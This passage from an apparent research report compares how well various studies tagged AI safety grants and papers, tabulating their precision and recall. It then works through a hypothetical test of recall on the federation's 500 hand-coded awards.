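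| Federation of American Scientists: trustworthy AI awards | 500 | Not reported | Not reported for the search | Assumed high, not measured | Not reported |
| Yamashita and colleagues: AI grants | Unclear | Unclear | None in the team's summary | None in the team's summary | Unclear |
| Schoeberl and Dohmen: AI grants | 200 | Unclear | No rate published | No rate published | Unclear |
| ETO: AI safety papers | 2,806, of which 256 twice | Staff, number not reported | 73% | 80% | 75%, not corrected for chance |
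| *How much of ML research is about AI safety*: papers | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-4 coding of NSF education awards | 600 in the main check | 2 | 85 to 88% | 76 to 94% | 83% on 280 difficult awards |
| Senate list of DEI awards, checked by Scott Alexander | 100 | 1 | 40%, or 60% with borderline awards | Not measured | None, with one reader |
| Gao and Wang: AI papers | 100 found by the search, 100 with existing labels | Not reported | 83% | About 87% | Not reported |

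The precision and recall figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies differ in what category they tagged, how they defined it and how they chose the test records. Only ETO measured both for AI safety, using papers rather than grants. Nobody seems to have published a recall figure for tagging AI safety grants.

Anyone with a word list or classifier could, with little extra work, run a first test on the federation's spreadsheet of 500 hand-coded awards and compare the results with the federation's categories. If about 15 of the awards were mainly about robustness and safety, and the tagger found 12 of them, measured recall would be 80 per cent, with an interval of 55 to 93 per cent. That interval is too wide for correcting a funding total, but the test would still reveal a method that misses most safety awards.
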